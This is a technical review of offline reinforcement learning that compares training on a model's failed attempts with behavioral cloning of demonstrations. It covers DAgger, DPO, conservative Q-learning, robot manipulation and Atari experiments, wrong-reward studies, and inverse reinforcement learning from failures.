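# Learning from a model's own failures compared with learning from demonstrations alone in offline reinforcement learning

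## Demonstrations, a model's own attempts, and how each is used in training

Offline reinforcement learning trains a model to act using existing recordings, with no new attempts during training. Some of the recordings may be demonstrations, in which a person or a stronger model does the task well. Others may be the model's own attempts, many of which fail, as when a robot drops a cup or a language model gets an algebra problem wrong. The simplest method discards the failures and trains the model to copy the demonstrations. The alternative is to train on the failures too, on the theory that they show where this particular model goes wrong, which demonstrations do not.

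Researchers disagree about how much learning from failures adds. *Aletheia* (Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych, 2026), a study of models that judge computer code, reports that in the literature on failed samples, successes matter more than failures in some experiments and less in others. Some of this disagreement probably comes from comparisons that change several things at once, so it helps to define the terms first.

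### A robot on a bridge

Suppose a small wheeled robot has to cross a narrow bridge in 20 steps. At each step it steers left, goes straight or steers right. It gets a reward of 1 for reaching the far side and 0 for falling off. Its situation at a given moment (say, near the left edge at step 7) is the *state*. A *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each state. One complete run of the policy, whether the robot crosses or falls, is a *rollout*, or trajectory. A recording of a skilled driver steering the robot safely across by remote control is a *demonstration*.

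*Behavioral cloning* trains a policy on demonstrations with ordinary supervised learning. Each recorded moment becomes a training pair, with the state as input and the driver's action as the right answer. Training raises the probability that the network gives to that action, and it doesn't use rewards. For language models, the same procedure is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The state is the text so far, and the action is the next token, which is a word or piece of a word.

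Reinforcement learning does use the reward, so it needs a way to measure how promising a situation is. *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a tutorial by Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), describes the standard measures. The *value* of a state, V(s), is the total reward to expect from that state onward under the policy. The *Q-value*, Q(s, a), is the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s and then following the policy. The *advantage*, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), is how much better an action is than what the policy does on average in the same state. Here are some invented numbers for the robot near the left edge.

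| Action | Probability under the policy | Q-value | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steer right | 0.5 | 0.9 | +0.25 |
| Go straight | 0.4 | 0.5 | −0.15 |
| Steer left | 0.1 | 0.0 | −0.65 |

The value of the state is the average of the Q-values weighted by the probabilities, 0.45 + 0.20 + 0 = 0.65. Going straight succeeds half the time but still has a negative advantage, because the policy's average is higher. Conversely, a rollout that ends in the water can contain a dozen good steps before the bad one. Working out which steps caused the result is called *credit assignment*, and it is a large part of why failures are hard to learn from.

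An offline reinforcement learning algorithm receives a fixed set of states, actions, rewards and next states, and has to find the best policy it can from those alone. Unlike cloning, it aims to do better than whoever produced the data. To do so, it must estimate what would have happened under actions nobody took, and the accuracy of those estimates depends on the data's coverage. In *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning over Behavioral Cloning?*, Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022) measure coverage with a coefficient that bounds the ratio of how often the best policy takes any action in any state to how often the dataset does. A coefficient of 1 means that the data came from the best policy. The coefficient grows large when the data mostly show states that policy never reaches.

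*On-policy* data are samples from the current version of the policy in training. Each update changes the policy slightly, so rollouts collected before the update are no longer on-policy.

### Compounding error

Suppose the skilled driver never strays from the middle of the bridge. The cloned policy copies the driver well but not perfectly, and at some point it drifts toward the edge, where no demonstration shows what to do. Its output is now close to a guess, and a wrong guess takes the robot further out, to an even less familiar state, a problem called *compounding error*.

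*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) states the classic bound, which Ross and Bagnell had proved shortly before. Let ε be the probability that the cloned policy picks a wrong action in the states the expert visits, and T the length of the task. If each step costs at most 1, the policy's total cost can exceed the expert's by as much as T²ε. One factor of T arises because the first mistake can happen at any step, and the other because the policy may then go wrong at every remaining step.

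With a 1% chance of error at each step, a 20-step bridge crossing has an average of 0.2 wrong actions if mistakes don't affect later steps. If the first mistake makes every later action wrong, the average is about 2. Doubling the bridge to 40 steps raises the first average to 0.4 and the second to about 7.

More demonstrations don't necessarily help. Ross and colleagues trained a controller to steer a kart in a racing game, using a human player's laps on a track floating in space. Adding more of the player's laps did not reduce the controller's average number of falls per lap, because the laps were all much alike and none showed how to recover. In a Super Mario game, the expert was a planning program that always jumped over obstacles from a distance, and the controller trained to imitate it got stuck against them.

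Their remedy is *DAgger*, short for dataset aggregation. It works like this:

1. Train a first policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let that policy act, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of those states.
4. Add the new pairs to all the earlier data, retrain, and go back to step 2.

With one lap of data per round, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds. The bound on the extra loss also improves, to about uTε, where ε is now the error rate on the learner's own states and u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the loss if the expert takes over right afterward. If the expert can recover within a few steps, as when the kart drifts toward the edge of the bridge, u is small and the bound grows only in proportion to T. If one mistake is fatal, as when the kart falls off, u can be as large as T and the bound becomes quadratic again.

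DAgger supports training on the situations the learner reaches in its own attempts, which is a narrower claim than that the learner benefits from learning from failure. The expert still supplies the correct action in each situation, and the algorithm never uses the information that a lap ended badly.

The T² result is also a worst case, and later theory has narrowed it. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) analyzes cloning with the logarithmic loss, the usual choice for language models, which penalizes the policy by the negative log of the probability it gave to the expert's action. It proves that, for a deterministic expert, the number of demonstrations needed does not have to grow with the length of the task. This holds if the total reward stays within a fixed range however long the task is (as on the bridge, with its single 0 or 1) and the same network is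 used at every time step. If rewards accrue at each step, the number needed grows linearly with length. The proof also assumes that the network can represent the expert exactly, and the result may depend heavily on that assumption. In the experiments of *To Distill or Decide?* (2025), cloning got markedly worse as tasks got longer, and DAgger less so. The paper suggests that the cause is more a policy class that can't express what the expert does than a shortage of data.

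The theory is harsher for robots. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, show that when actions are continuous quantities such as steering angles, the error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a system that naturally damps out disturbances. The result covers any smooth, deterministic policy learned from expert data alone, including one trained with offline reinforcement learning instead of cloning. More elaborate policies, such as those that commit to several actions at a time, can avoid the problem, and so can demonstrations varied enough to cover states near the ideal path. But if the system itself is unstable, they prove that no method using only expert recordings can avoid exponential error growth. This is probably the strongest theoretical argument for collecting data other than clean demonstrations,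 though that data need not be failures.

Cloned robots can also fail for reasons other than compounding error. Human demonstrators act on memory and other information that the recording leaves out, and a policy that receives only the last frame or two can't reproduce that behavior. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examined why robots do better when they carry out several planned actions before taking a new observation. The usual explanation is that fewer decisions give errors fewer chances to compound, but on a simulated furniture-assembly task, a DAgger-style correction changed this advantage much less than replacing the expert with one whose actions depended only on the current state.

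Language models have a version of this problem called *exposure bias*: in training they continue text that someone else wrote, but in use they continue their own. One remedy, *on-policy distillation*, closely parallels DAgger. As *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* (2026) describes it, a student model writes a response and a teacher model supplies a target for every token. Training on the student's own states is not quite enough, however. *CoRD* (2026) reports that, before training, the two models' predictions differ 1.5 to 2.4 times as much on states the teacher reaches as on text the student wrote. On-policy distillation leaves most of that gap in place.

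### Who produced it, did it succeed, and what does training do with it

A demonstration differs from a model's failed rollout in three ways: someone else produced it, it succeeded, and the model is trained to copy it, while the rollout is used differently. If a method that uses the model's failures beats plain behavior cloning, any of these differences could be the reason.

Whether an attempt failed, which model produced it, and how it is used in training can vary independently. *ReflectRL* (2026) has a weaker model reflect on a stronger model's failed attempts, which helped reflection more than the weaker model's own failures did. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) keeps the supervised loss fixed and varies how fresh the data is. Continually resampling from the current policy achieved the paper's aim of shorter reasoning at the same accuracy, whereas training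 on fixed batches shortened reasoning only modestly and hurt accuracy a good deal.

Lin, Chen and Zhang's *ReNIO* (2026) sorts a student model's outputs by whether the final answer was right. In on-policy distillation with a 1.7-billion-parameter student, training only on the incorrect outputs beat training only on the correct ones by an average of 2.59 points across three sets of competition mathematics problems. Because a teacher corrected the student token by token in both cases, the experiment shows which outputs are more useful to correct, but not what a model could learn from the label "wrong" alone.

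*Aletheia* comes closer to separating the factors. Venkatkrishna and colleagues trained models to pick the one correct program out of two to five candidates. Their baseline was GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples several attempts at the same problem and pushes each one up or down according to how it compares with the group's average. They then took away one ingredient at a time:

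| Ingredient removed | Replacement | Loss in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Failed attempts | Copying only the model's correct attempts | About 12.6 points at every model size |
| On-policy sampling | DPO on a fixed dataset | 23.27 points at 1.5 billion parameters, 6.65 at 14 billion |

So both ingredients mattered, and their effects changed differently as the models grew. The lower row mixes two changes, since moving to DPO (explained below) changes the loss function as well as the source of the data. The smallest DPO model also produced a readable verdict only 43% of the time, which accounts for much of its collapse.

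In practice, the three choices partly depend on one another. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's guide, warns against using another model's attempts in GRPO. GRPO uses the ratio between the policy's new and old probabilities for each attempt, which is meaningless if the old policy never produced the attempt. SFT and DPO can train on another model's attempts.

### What to do with a failed attempt

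If the robot rolls off the bridge, there are at least six things we can do with the recording.

- Discard it. The developer keeps the attempts that succeeded and fine-tunes on those, which is *success-only training*, also called rejection fine-tuning.
- Weight it down. Training copies every attempt, but a multiplier that shrinks with the reward makes the poor ones count for little.
- Label it and condition on the label. The policy trains on everything with a tag for success or failure as an extra input, and at test time the user sets the tag to "success".
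- Train a value function on it. The fall lowers the estimated Q-values of the actions that led to it, and the policy shifts toward actions with higher estimates.
- Contrast it with a success. A single loss raises the good attempt relative to the bad one, and here it may matter whether the bad one was a near miss or a wild error.
- Relabel it with the goal it did reach. A robot arm that misses the red bin and drops its block in the blue one has recorded a decent demonstration of how to reach the blue bin.

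DAgger uses a bad attempt by asking an expert what the right action would have been. The list omits this method because it requires an expert to be available.

In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) distinguish methods by whether they have a *negative gradient*, meaning that they explicitly push down the probability of particular samples. Discarding or down-weighting samples never does this, because the smallest multiplier either can apply is zero. Contrastive losses do lower the probability of particular samples, and so do standard on-policy reinforcement learning algorithms, which compare each reward with an average and apply a negative multiplier to any sample whose reward is below it.

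### The DPO loss

The best-known contrastive loss is direct preference optimization, or DPO, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*. The data are triples: a prompt x, a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻. The loss is

L = −E[ log σ( β log( π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x) ) − β log( π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x) ) ) ]

Here π is the model in training, and π_ref is the reference model, a frozen copy usually taken after supervised fine-tuning. The first log ratio measures how much more likely the preferred response is under π than under π_ref, and the second does the same for the rejected response. Their difference is the margin. The function σ maps the margin to a number between 0 and 1, which serves as the model's probability that the preferred response is better. The negative log turns a low probability into a high loss, and E averages over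 the dataset. A larger value of the constant β keeps the trained model closer to the reference model.

Rafailov and colleagues derive the formula from an ordinary reinforcement learning objective, which is to maximize a reward while keeping the policy close to the reference model. The best policy for any given reward has a known form, and solving for the reward gives β log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared, so there is no need to train a separate reward model.

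Each update raises the log probability of y⁺ and lowers that of y⁻. Each pair is weighted by how badly the model currently ranks it, so pairs it already ranks correctly by a wide margin have little effect. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the model could degenerate.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two log ratios. Suppose the preferred response becomes twice as likely as under the reference model and the rejected one half as likely. The margin is β log 4. If the preferred response instead falls to half its reference probability and the rejected one to an eighth, the margin and the loss are the same, even though the model has become less likely to produce the preferred response.

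The DPO loss also doesn't depend on where the response pairs came from. In the original method, people rank pairs of responses sampled from the reference model, so the rejected ones are the model's own. But Rafailov and colleagues also allow for public preference datasets, whose responses may come from another model. A reader who knows only that a model was trained with DPO therefore knows how training used the rejected responses, but not which model produced them.

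### Strict and loose meanings of "offline"

Training is offline in the strict sense, which Levine and colleagues use, when the dataset is collected once and doesn't change during training. Behavioral cloning on a set of demonstrations fits this definition, and so does DPO on a downloaded set of preferences.

Many of the experiments relevant to learning from failure are offline only within each round of training. The developer samples a batch of attempts from the model, labels them, trains on the batch as if it were a fixed dataset, and then samples again from the improved model. An older term for this is "growing batch" reinforcement learning, as opposed to "pure batch", where the dataset never changes. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) treats the distinction as a matter of degree, set by the number of training steps s between refreshes of the model that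 generates the samples. Training is fully online at s = 1 and strictly offline if that model is never refreshed.

In much preference training, people rank one batch of responses, a reward model is trained on those rankings, and the policy then generates new responses for the reward model to score. Tajwar and colleagues class this as a form of offline reinforcement learning because people rank no more responses after the first batch.

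How often the samples are refreshed matters particularly for failures. At the start of a round, the failed attempts in the batch show the current policy's mistakes. A few hundred updates later, the policy may have stopped making them. Further training on the same batch would then penalize mistakes that are already rare, without covering newer ones.

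## Noisy attempts against expert demonstrations in robot control and games

By 2022, studies had found that offline reinforcement learning easily beat behavioral cloning on some robot tasks but lost to it on others, even when the demonstrations were poor. Kumar and colleagues investigated which conditions favor each method. In one experiment, they used behavioral cloning on expert demonstrations and offline reinforcement learning on an equal number of noisy attempts, many of which failed. On three simulated robot tasks, the policies trained on noisy attempts had success rates above 85%, compared with at most 33% for those trained on demonstrations.

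That gap is very large, but the experiment changes both the data and the algorithm. Other experiments, with human demonstrations and with deliberately wrong rewards, suggest that such a gain can come from something other than the failures.

### Conservative Q-learning

The algorithm in that experiment was conservative Q-learning (CQL), which *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) introduced. It addresses a weakness of ordinary Q-learning, which fits each Q-value to a target, the reward just received plus the estimated value of the next state. If the network overrates an action that isn't in the dataset, the policy shifts toward that action, and the inflated estimate spreads into the targets for earlier states. A robot training online would try the action, fall off the bridge and correct the estimate, but a robot training offline can't try the action, so the error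 remains.

CQL adds a penalty to the usual loss. *Exclusively Penalized Q-learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) writes the result as

L = ½ E[ (Q(s, a) − target)² ] + α E[ Q(s, a from the policy) − Q(s, a from the data) ]

The first term pulls each recorded action's Q-value toward its target. The second term, whose strength is set by α, lowers the Q-values of actions the current policy would choose and raises those of recorded actions. Levine and colleagues explain that the first term anchors the Q-values of recorded actions, so the penalty falls mostly on untried actions with suspiciously high estimates. With a suitable α, the policy's estimated value in a state is on average below its true value.

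A recorded fall therefore has two opposite effects on the Q-values that CQL assigns to the steps leading up to it. The first term lowers them because no reward followed, and the second term raises them somewhat merely because the steps are in the dataset.

### Two bounds on the loss

For their proofs, Kumar and colleagues analyze a simpler relative of CQL on problems with a finite list of states. It subtracts a penalty from each reward, and the penalty shrinks as the dataset holds more examples of that action in that state. Let H be the effective horizon (roughly, how many steps ahead matter), S the number of states, N the number of recorded steps, and C the coverage coefficient from the previous section, which is 1 when the data come from the best policy. Each attempt earns a total reward of at most 1, as on the bridge. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the expected loss compared with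 the best policy is at most:

- for cloning, (C − 1)H/2 + SH/N
- for conservative offline reinforcement learning, √(CSH/N) + CSH/N

The first part of the cloning bound does not contain N. If the demonstrator is imperfect, the clone reproduces the imperfections no matter how many demonstrations it gets, and the lost reward grows with the horizon. With H = 100 and C = 1.01, that part is already 0.5, which is half of the maximum total reward. In the second bound, C only multiplies terms that shrink as the dataset grows.

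With a perfect expert, C is 1 and the cloning bound falls to SH/N. Kumar and colleagues prove that no offline method can do better in this case in the worst case, apart from logarithmic factors. The clone takes the right action in every state the demonstrations reach, so all of the remaining loss comes from states missing from the dataset. A Q-function has no data on those states either, so both methods choose arbitrarily there. Rewards don't help, because they cover only the recorded states and actions. Beating cloning on such data takes a further assumption, for instance that similar states call for similar actions.

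### Critical states

One such assumption concerns how many steps matter. Kumar and colleagues illustrate it with an agent that has to reach a goal through two wide areas joined by a thin tunnel. Almost any rough heading works in the wide areas, but only a few actions avoid the walls in the tunnel, so the states there are *critical*. They define a non-critical state as one where a large set of actions has Q-values within ε/H of the best, for some small ε, and the remaining actions are clearly worse.

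Cloning tries to match the demonstrator's choices everywhere, including where the choice hardly matters. A method with Q-values only has to find one of the many good-enough actions. If any policy spends at most a fraction 1/H of its time in critical states, or about one step per attempt, offline reinforcement learning can come out ahead. A robot arm reaching for a cup roughly fits this description, since only the grasp itself needs precision. A walk along a cliff edge doesn't fit it at all, and neither does a very narrow bridge. (Researchers later looked for critical steps in mathematical solutions too.)

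However, the proof assumes that the dataset contains every action in every state at least some minimum number of times. Clean expert demonstrations would hardly ever satisfy this condition, because experts don't demonstrate bad actions.

### Why noise can help

The most relevant theorem for learning from failure compares noisy data with expert data. Its coverage condition requires that, for some threshold b, any state-action pair that makes up at least b/H of the best policy's steps also makes up at least b of the dataset. If H is 100 and b is 0.001, a pair that occurs once in 100,000 of the best policy's steps must make up at least one in 1,000 recorded steps. The dataset must therefore overrepresent rare pairs, and noise can do this by knocking the robot off its usual path.

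Under this condition, with b set to about √H/N, the loss of conservative offline reinforcement learning grows in proportion to √H, while the loss of cloning on expert data grows in proportion to H. This result compares only growth rates. It gives no useful guarantee about a particular robot, because at that setting the √H term no longer shrinks with more data, and √H is larger than 1, the most any policy can lose in this setup.

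The condition also requires many examples of what the *best* policy would do in rare situations, but these need not come from failed attempts. A noisy attempt in which the robot drifts to the edge and steers back provides such examples, while one in which it falls may not. Kumar and colleagues argue informally that failed attempts branching off from a good path show the learner what to avoid, which is information cloning can't use. That seems plausible, but the theorem doesn't depend on it.

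### The robot and Atari experiments

In the three robot tasks, a simulated arm clears any obstruction from a drawer, opens it and grasps the object inside. It gets a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise. For the expert data, Kumar and colleagues ran a hand-written control program and kept 5,000 successful attempts per task. For the noisy data, they added noise to the program and kept all 5,000 attempts, including failures. On average, the noisy program succeeded with the drawers 40–50% of the time and at grasping objects 70%.

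| Task | Cloning, expert data | CQL, expert data, untuned | CQL, expert data, tuned | CQL, noisy data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open drawer, grasp | 33.2% | 22.8% | 51.9% | 92.4% |
| Close upper drawer, open lower, grasp | 17.4% | 20.0% | 49.7% | 90.3% |
| Move object, open drawer, grasp | 14.5% | 12.3% | 23.5% | 85.7% |

The two middle columns help separate the effect of the data from that of the algorithm, and the data mattered more. Replacing cloning with tuned CQL on the same expert data adds 9 to 32 points. Keeping CQL but replacing the expert data with noisy data adds another 41 to 62.

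Unlike the expert data, the noisy data include failures, and their successes are more varied, with wobbles and recoveries that the clean program never produced. Separating the effects of these two differences would require cloning only the successful noisy attempts, or running CQL on those alone, and the comparison includes neither. In their theory section, Kumar and colleagues predict that cloning the best attempts would scale worse with the horizon, but a prediction from worst-case bounds doesn't show what would happen in these tasks.

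The cloning baseline is also surprisingly weak. Its success rate was 14.5% after 5,000 flawless demonstrations, which leaves much room for any change to help.

On seven Atari games, the expert data were a million steps from the end of another agent's training. The noisy data replaced half of those with steps from the beginning of that agent's training, when it was mostly exploring. CQL trained on the noisy data scored higher than cloning on expert data in five games, sometimes by a lot (157.5 against 41.1 in Asterix), and lower in Pong and Q*bert. It beat tuned CQL trained on expert data in only four of the seven. Most of the Atari evidence therefore supports using CQL more clearly than it supports using noisy data.

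Another Atari comparison trains two methods on the same noisy data. One estimates Q-values for the policy that collected the data and then improves on that policy once, whereas CQL keeps repeating both steps. CQL won in five of seven games, again losing in Pong and Q*bert. The likely reason is *stitching*. If one failed attempt begins well, another ends well, and both pass through the same state, repeated updates carry the value of the good ending back to the good beginning. The learner can then combine the good parts of the two failures into a success that nobody recorded.

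In all of these experiments, the failures came from a noisy control program or an earlier stage of a different agent, rather than from the learner. Kumar and colleagues suggest using the model's own attempts by training a behavioral clone, saving its attempts during evaluation, and running offline reinforcement learning on those together with the demonstrations. They did not test this, though later real-robot systems did something similar.

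More noise can also hurt performance. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) mixed expert and random data for two simulated walking robots, and CQL performed worse as the share of random data rose. Random actions rarely reach the states near a good gait, so they add data without the coverage that the theorem requires.

### How much depended on tuning

Without tuning, CQL was often no better than cloning, and sometimes far worse. In a medium-sized maze with a simulated four-legged robot, cloning on expert data reached the goal 53.2% of the time, compared with 20.8% for untuned CQL. Tuning raised CQL's success rate to 55.9%.

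The procedure used no new attempts. Kumar and colleagues watched the average Q-value during training. If it fell steadily, they took this as a sign of overfitting and applied dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network. If it settled at a stable level, they suspected underfitting and added a term that increases the network's effective capacity. They gave cloning an advantage by picking the checkpoint that did best in actual tests.

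The results on human data were much less impressive. In the Adroit tasks, a simulated robot hand with 24 joints learns from a person's demonstrations. Tuned CQL beat cloning at hammering (78.1% against 71.0%), lost at opening a door (79.1% against 86.3%) and roughly tied at twirling a pen (74.1% against 73.0%). Both scored zero at moving a ball. These results show that CQL's advantage depends on who produced the data, but they don't test learning from failure because the datasets contain only demonstrations.

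### Human demonstrations favor cloning

Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues had already found a larger difference of this kind in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (2021). They trained six algorithms on data from a reinforcement learning agent at various stages of training, from one skilled human operator, and from six operators of mixed skill. One of the algorithms was BCQ, which does Q-learning but restricts the policy to actions resembling those in the data. Another was cloning with a recurrent network, which has a memory of earlier observations.

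| Task and data source | Cloning | Cloning with memory | BCQ | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a cube, machine data | 65.3% | 70.7% | 91.3% | 64.0% |
| Move a can, machine data | 64.7% | 68.7% | 75.3% | 1.3% |
| Move a can, skilled human | 95.3% | 100% | 88.7% | 38.0% |
| Place a square nut, skilled human | 78.7% | 84.0% | 50.0% | 5.3% |
| Place a square nut, six humans | 52.7% | 78.0% | 14.0% | 0.7% |
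| Move a can, paired human successes and failures | 64.0% | 70.0% | 44.7% | 6.0% |

BCQ beats both forms of cloning on machine data but loses to them on human data, often badly. Lack of memory probably explains part of this, since BCQ and CQL, like plain cloning, use only the current observation. CQL does so poorly even on one of the machine datasets that it may be badly tuned or unsuited to these tasks. Kumar and colleagues' tuning results make that more likely, although their tuned CQL only matched cloning on human data.

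The last row is the study's most direct test of learning from failure. One operator recorded two attempts from each of 100 starting positions, one that put the can in the bin and one that deliberately threw it outside. Plain cloning, which copied the throws along with the successes, did better than BCQ and CQL, which had the outcome labels. This is surprising because the dataset seems ideal for learning what to avoid, with matching starting positions and a bad action that is easy to spot. The best result, 75.3%, came from IRIS, a method that combines memory with a learned value function.

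There is again no run that discards the failures, but other results in the study indicate how one would have done. On the same can-moving task, cloning with memory reached 92.0% from 100 demonstrations by inexperienced operators and 99.3% from 100 by experienced ones, both well above 75.3%. The comparison is rough because the operators and starting positions differ, but deleting the 100 throws would probably have worked better than every method that Mandlekar and colleagues trained on them.

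These failures were also staged. A person who deliberately throws a can out of the bin shows a mistake that a trained policy might never make, so the robot learns little from it about its own weaknesses. The benchmark is still in use. *RoMAN-Flow* (2026), for example, tests a new offline method on the six operators' demonstrations of three tasks.

### Good policies from wrong rewards

Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether offline reinforcement learning beats cloning on data that include failures because it learns from the failure labels. They kept the recorded states and actions but replaced every reward with zero, a random number, or its own negative. They trained about 16,000 agents in total, using five algorithms including CQL.

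In one task, a simulated one-legged robot has to hop forward without falling. Policies trained on the wrong rewards often did much better than cloning, and in some cases better than policies trained on the true rewards. They also stayed upright longer, although nothing in the rewards encouraged this.

The explanation has two parts, which the bridge example from the previous section illustrates. The first is a bias in the data. If each recording stops when the robot falls, failed attempts may last 7 steps and successful ones all 20, so long recordings tend to be good ones. The second is a pessimistic algorithm, one that assigns low values wherever data are missing. Where a recording breaks off, there are no data about what comes next, so the algorithm treats that future as bad and, working backward, learns to avoid the steps that lead there. Even if every reward is zero, it learns to follow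 the paths along which the recordings continue, which are the ones that cross the bridge.

A policy trained by behavioral cloning lacks this protection because it copies each recorded action in proportion to how often it occurs, including the last action before a fall.

Li and colleagues prove more generally that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately maximizes whatever reward it is given, subject to the constraint of staying within the data over the long run. If nearly every policy that satisfies this constraint is good, the reward hardly matters. Failures still contribute in this case through the point where their recordings stop, so they don't need to be labeled.

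The effect has limits. For a simulated running robot whose recordings all last exactly 1,000 steps, policies trained on wrong rewards did at best about as well as the clone in most cases. For the hopping robot, policies trained on wrong rewards generally did worse than those trained on true ones when the data came from many different policies, because a policy could then stay within the data in many ways, some of them bad. CQL was among the algorithms less tolerant of wrong rewards, failing almost completely on every dataset for one walking robot, though it still worked in a few manipulation tasks.

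So this mechanism may not explain the CQL results of Kumar and colleagues, but it does mean that their comparison can't show how much the labels contributed. Retraining on the same noisy data with zero, random and negated rewards would help show this, and Li and colleagues recommend it as a routine check for offline reinforcement learning.

In another experiment from the same study, the researchers deleted every unsafe step from a set of safety benchmarks and ran ordinary offline algorithms on the rest. The resulting policies were generally safe on all but one family of tasks. Overall, they performed about as well as the best specialized methods, which had the unsafe data and the safety labels. Deleting the unsafe steps left gaps in the data, and the algorithms' pessimism about actions missing from the data kept the policies from taking them.

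The other experiment resembles the drawer tasks, but its results favor cloning. On each of 15 manipulation tasks, the dataset had 10 attempts by a control program and 100 by the same program with random noise added to its actions. Cloning on this mixture often beat offline reinforcement learning with the true rewards. One possible reason is that the noise averaged zero, so a clone that learns the average action in each state roughly recovers the program's noise-free action, over a wider range of states. If so, cloning may also get much of the benefit of noisy data. Kumar and colleagues gave cloning only the clean data on the drawer tasks, so their results don't rule this out.

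### Collision data in robot navigation

Recent work on navigation uses failures more selectively. In *Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) train a wheeled robot to reach a goal in a cluttered room using a laser scanner, without a map for planning. Their dataset has 200,000 recorded steps, 90% from successful runs and 10% from runs that ended in a collision. A separate, already trained policy produced all the data.

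Wang and colleagues build on implicit Q-learning (IQL), which learns the values of recorded actions and then trains the policy to copy those actions, weighting each by exp(βA), where A is the action's estimated advantage and β is a constant. This weight is always positive, so the policy learns to copy even an action that led straight into a wall a little. To avoid this, they train the value estimates on both successful and failed runs but let the policy copy only the successful ones. Collisions can still change which actions from successful runs the policy copies most.

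| Method | Success rate | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning, successes only | 82.22% | 13.11% |
| IQL, successes only | 83.27% | 12.33% |
| IQL, successes and collisions mixed | 80.80% | 14.80% |
| IQL, collisions in the value estimates only | 85.33% | 10.89% |

Unlike the earlier comparisons, this one tests the same algorithm with and without failures. Mixing collisions into the training data made the robot worse, but using them only to train the value estimates made it better. That method lowered the robot's collision rate by only 1.44 percentage points compared with training on successes alone, and the reported standard deviations are 1.57 and 2.71 points, so the improvement could easily be chance. Its advantage over plain mixing may also come partly from using a smaller share of collisions, which made up only 1.5% of the samples that trained its value estimates, against about 10%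 of the mixed dataset.

### Failures in learned world models

A learner avoids copying bad actions if it predicts what the environment will do and leaves the choice of actions to a planner that uses those predictions. Such a predictor is called a *world model*. A recorded fall is a correct example of what happens when a robot steps off an edge, so a world model can learn from it without anyone working out which earlier step caused the fall.

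In *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors*, Six, Panse and colleagues (2026) have a language model write the world model as a program, compare its predictions with a few recordings, and revise the code. Earlier work of this kind used only successful demonstrations. In a grid world with deadly lava, such demonstrations may never show what happens when the agent steps into the lava. Six and colleagues therefore added failures and timed-out runs to the data for their grid-world tasks, and report that this improved performance in some environments.

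Six and colleagues also describe a case in which clean demonstrations did not show one of the task's rules. In a block-stacking task, a gripper moves along three columns and can observe only the column it is over. The 15 demonstrations came from an optimal solver, which never pushed the gripper against the end of the row. Several rules for what happens there fit the recordings, and the language model sometimes wrote the wrong one. The planner won 60% of its episodes with the learned programs and 97% with a correct, hand-written model. Six and colleagues attribute the part of this gap caused by faulty programs to this one rule. A clumsier demonstrator could have supplied the missing information and still finished every stack, since pushing against the end of the row does not make an attempt fail.

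## Imitation learning from demonstrations marked as failures

Many recordings come without rewards. Someone teaching a robot, for example, may only mark each one as good or bad. Behavioral cloning can't make sensible use of the bad ones. Reversing its objective would make every action in them less likely, but the robot still wouldn't learn what to do instead.

In the bridge example, marking every run as a success or failure gives the same information as a final reward of 1 or 0, so the methods below are closely related to offline reinforcement learning. They differ mainly in that they start by comparing what good and bad runs contain, often with only a few marked runs of each kind.

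### Inferring a reward from successes and failures

*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward function that would explain recorded behavior, then looks for a policy that earns a high reward. A standard version describes each run by a list of features, such as the share of steps the robot spends near the left edge, and requires the policy's average features to match those of the demonstrations. Many policies may meet this requirement, so the method selects the most random one to avoid adding patterns of behavior that the data don't support.

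*Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure* (Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson, 2016) extended this method to failed demonstrations. It notes that failures are readily available when a person learns a task by trial and error, and that in some tasks failing on purpose may be easier than succeeding. According to the survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), the policy still has to match the successes, but the objective gains a term Σ wₖzₖ, where zₖ is the gap between the policy's value for feature k and the failed runs' value, and wₖ is a learned weight. This term favors large gaps. Training focuses on fitting the successes first and on the failures later.

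Suppose successful crossings spend 5% of their steps near the left edge and failed ones spend 40%, while both spend 90% of their steps moving forward. The failures are further evidence for penalizing the edge, but they can't make the learner avoid moving forward, because its policy has to match the successes on that feature.

In simulation and on a real robot, the extended method learned faster and generalized better than the original, especially when there were few successful demonstrations. That makes sense, since a large set of successes would already provide most of the information that failures could add.

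However, inverse reinforcement learning is often not offline. Each time the reward changes, the learner must find a new policy, which requires either new attempts or knowledge of how actions change the state. A deep-network version in *Human-Interactive Subgoal Supervision for Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) requires a full table of transition probabilities as input.

### Subtracting the failures

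In *Ergodic imitation*, Kalinowska, Prabhakar and colleagues (2021) describe a task with a map of how much time to spend in each state. They make a map of the time each demonstration spends in each state, average the maps of the good demonstrations and subtract those of the bad ones. A controller then uses a model of the system's physics to plan movements that spend time in each region in proportion to the map's value there. A movement that matches these proportions exactly is *ergodic* with respect to the map.

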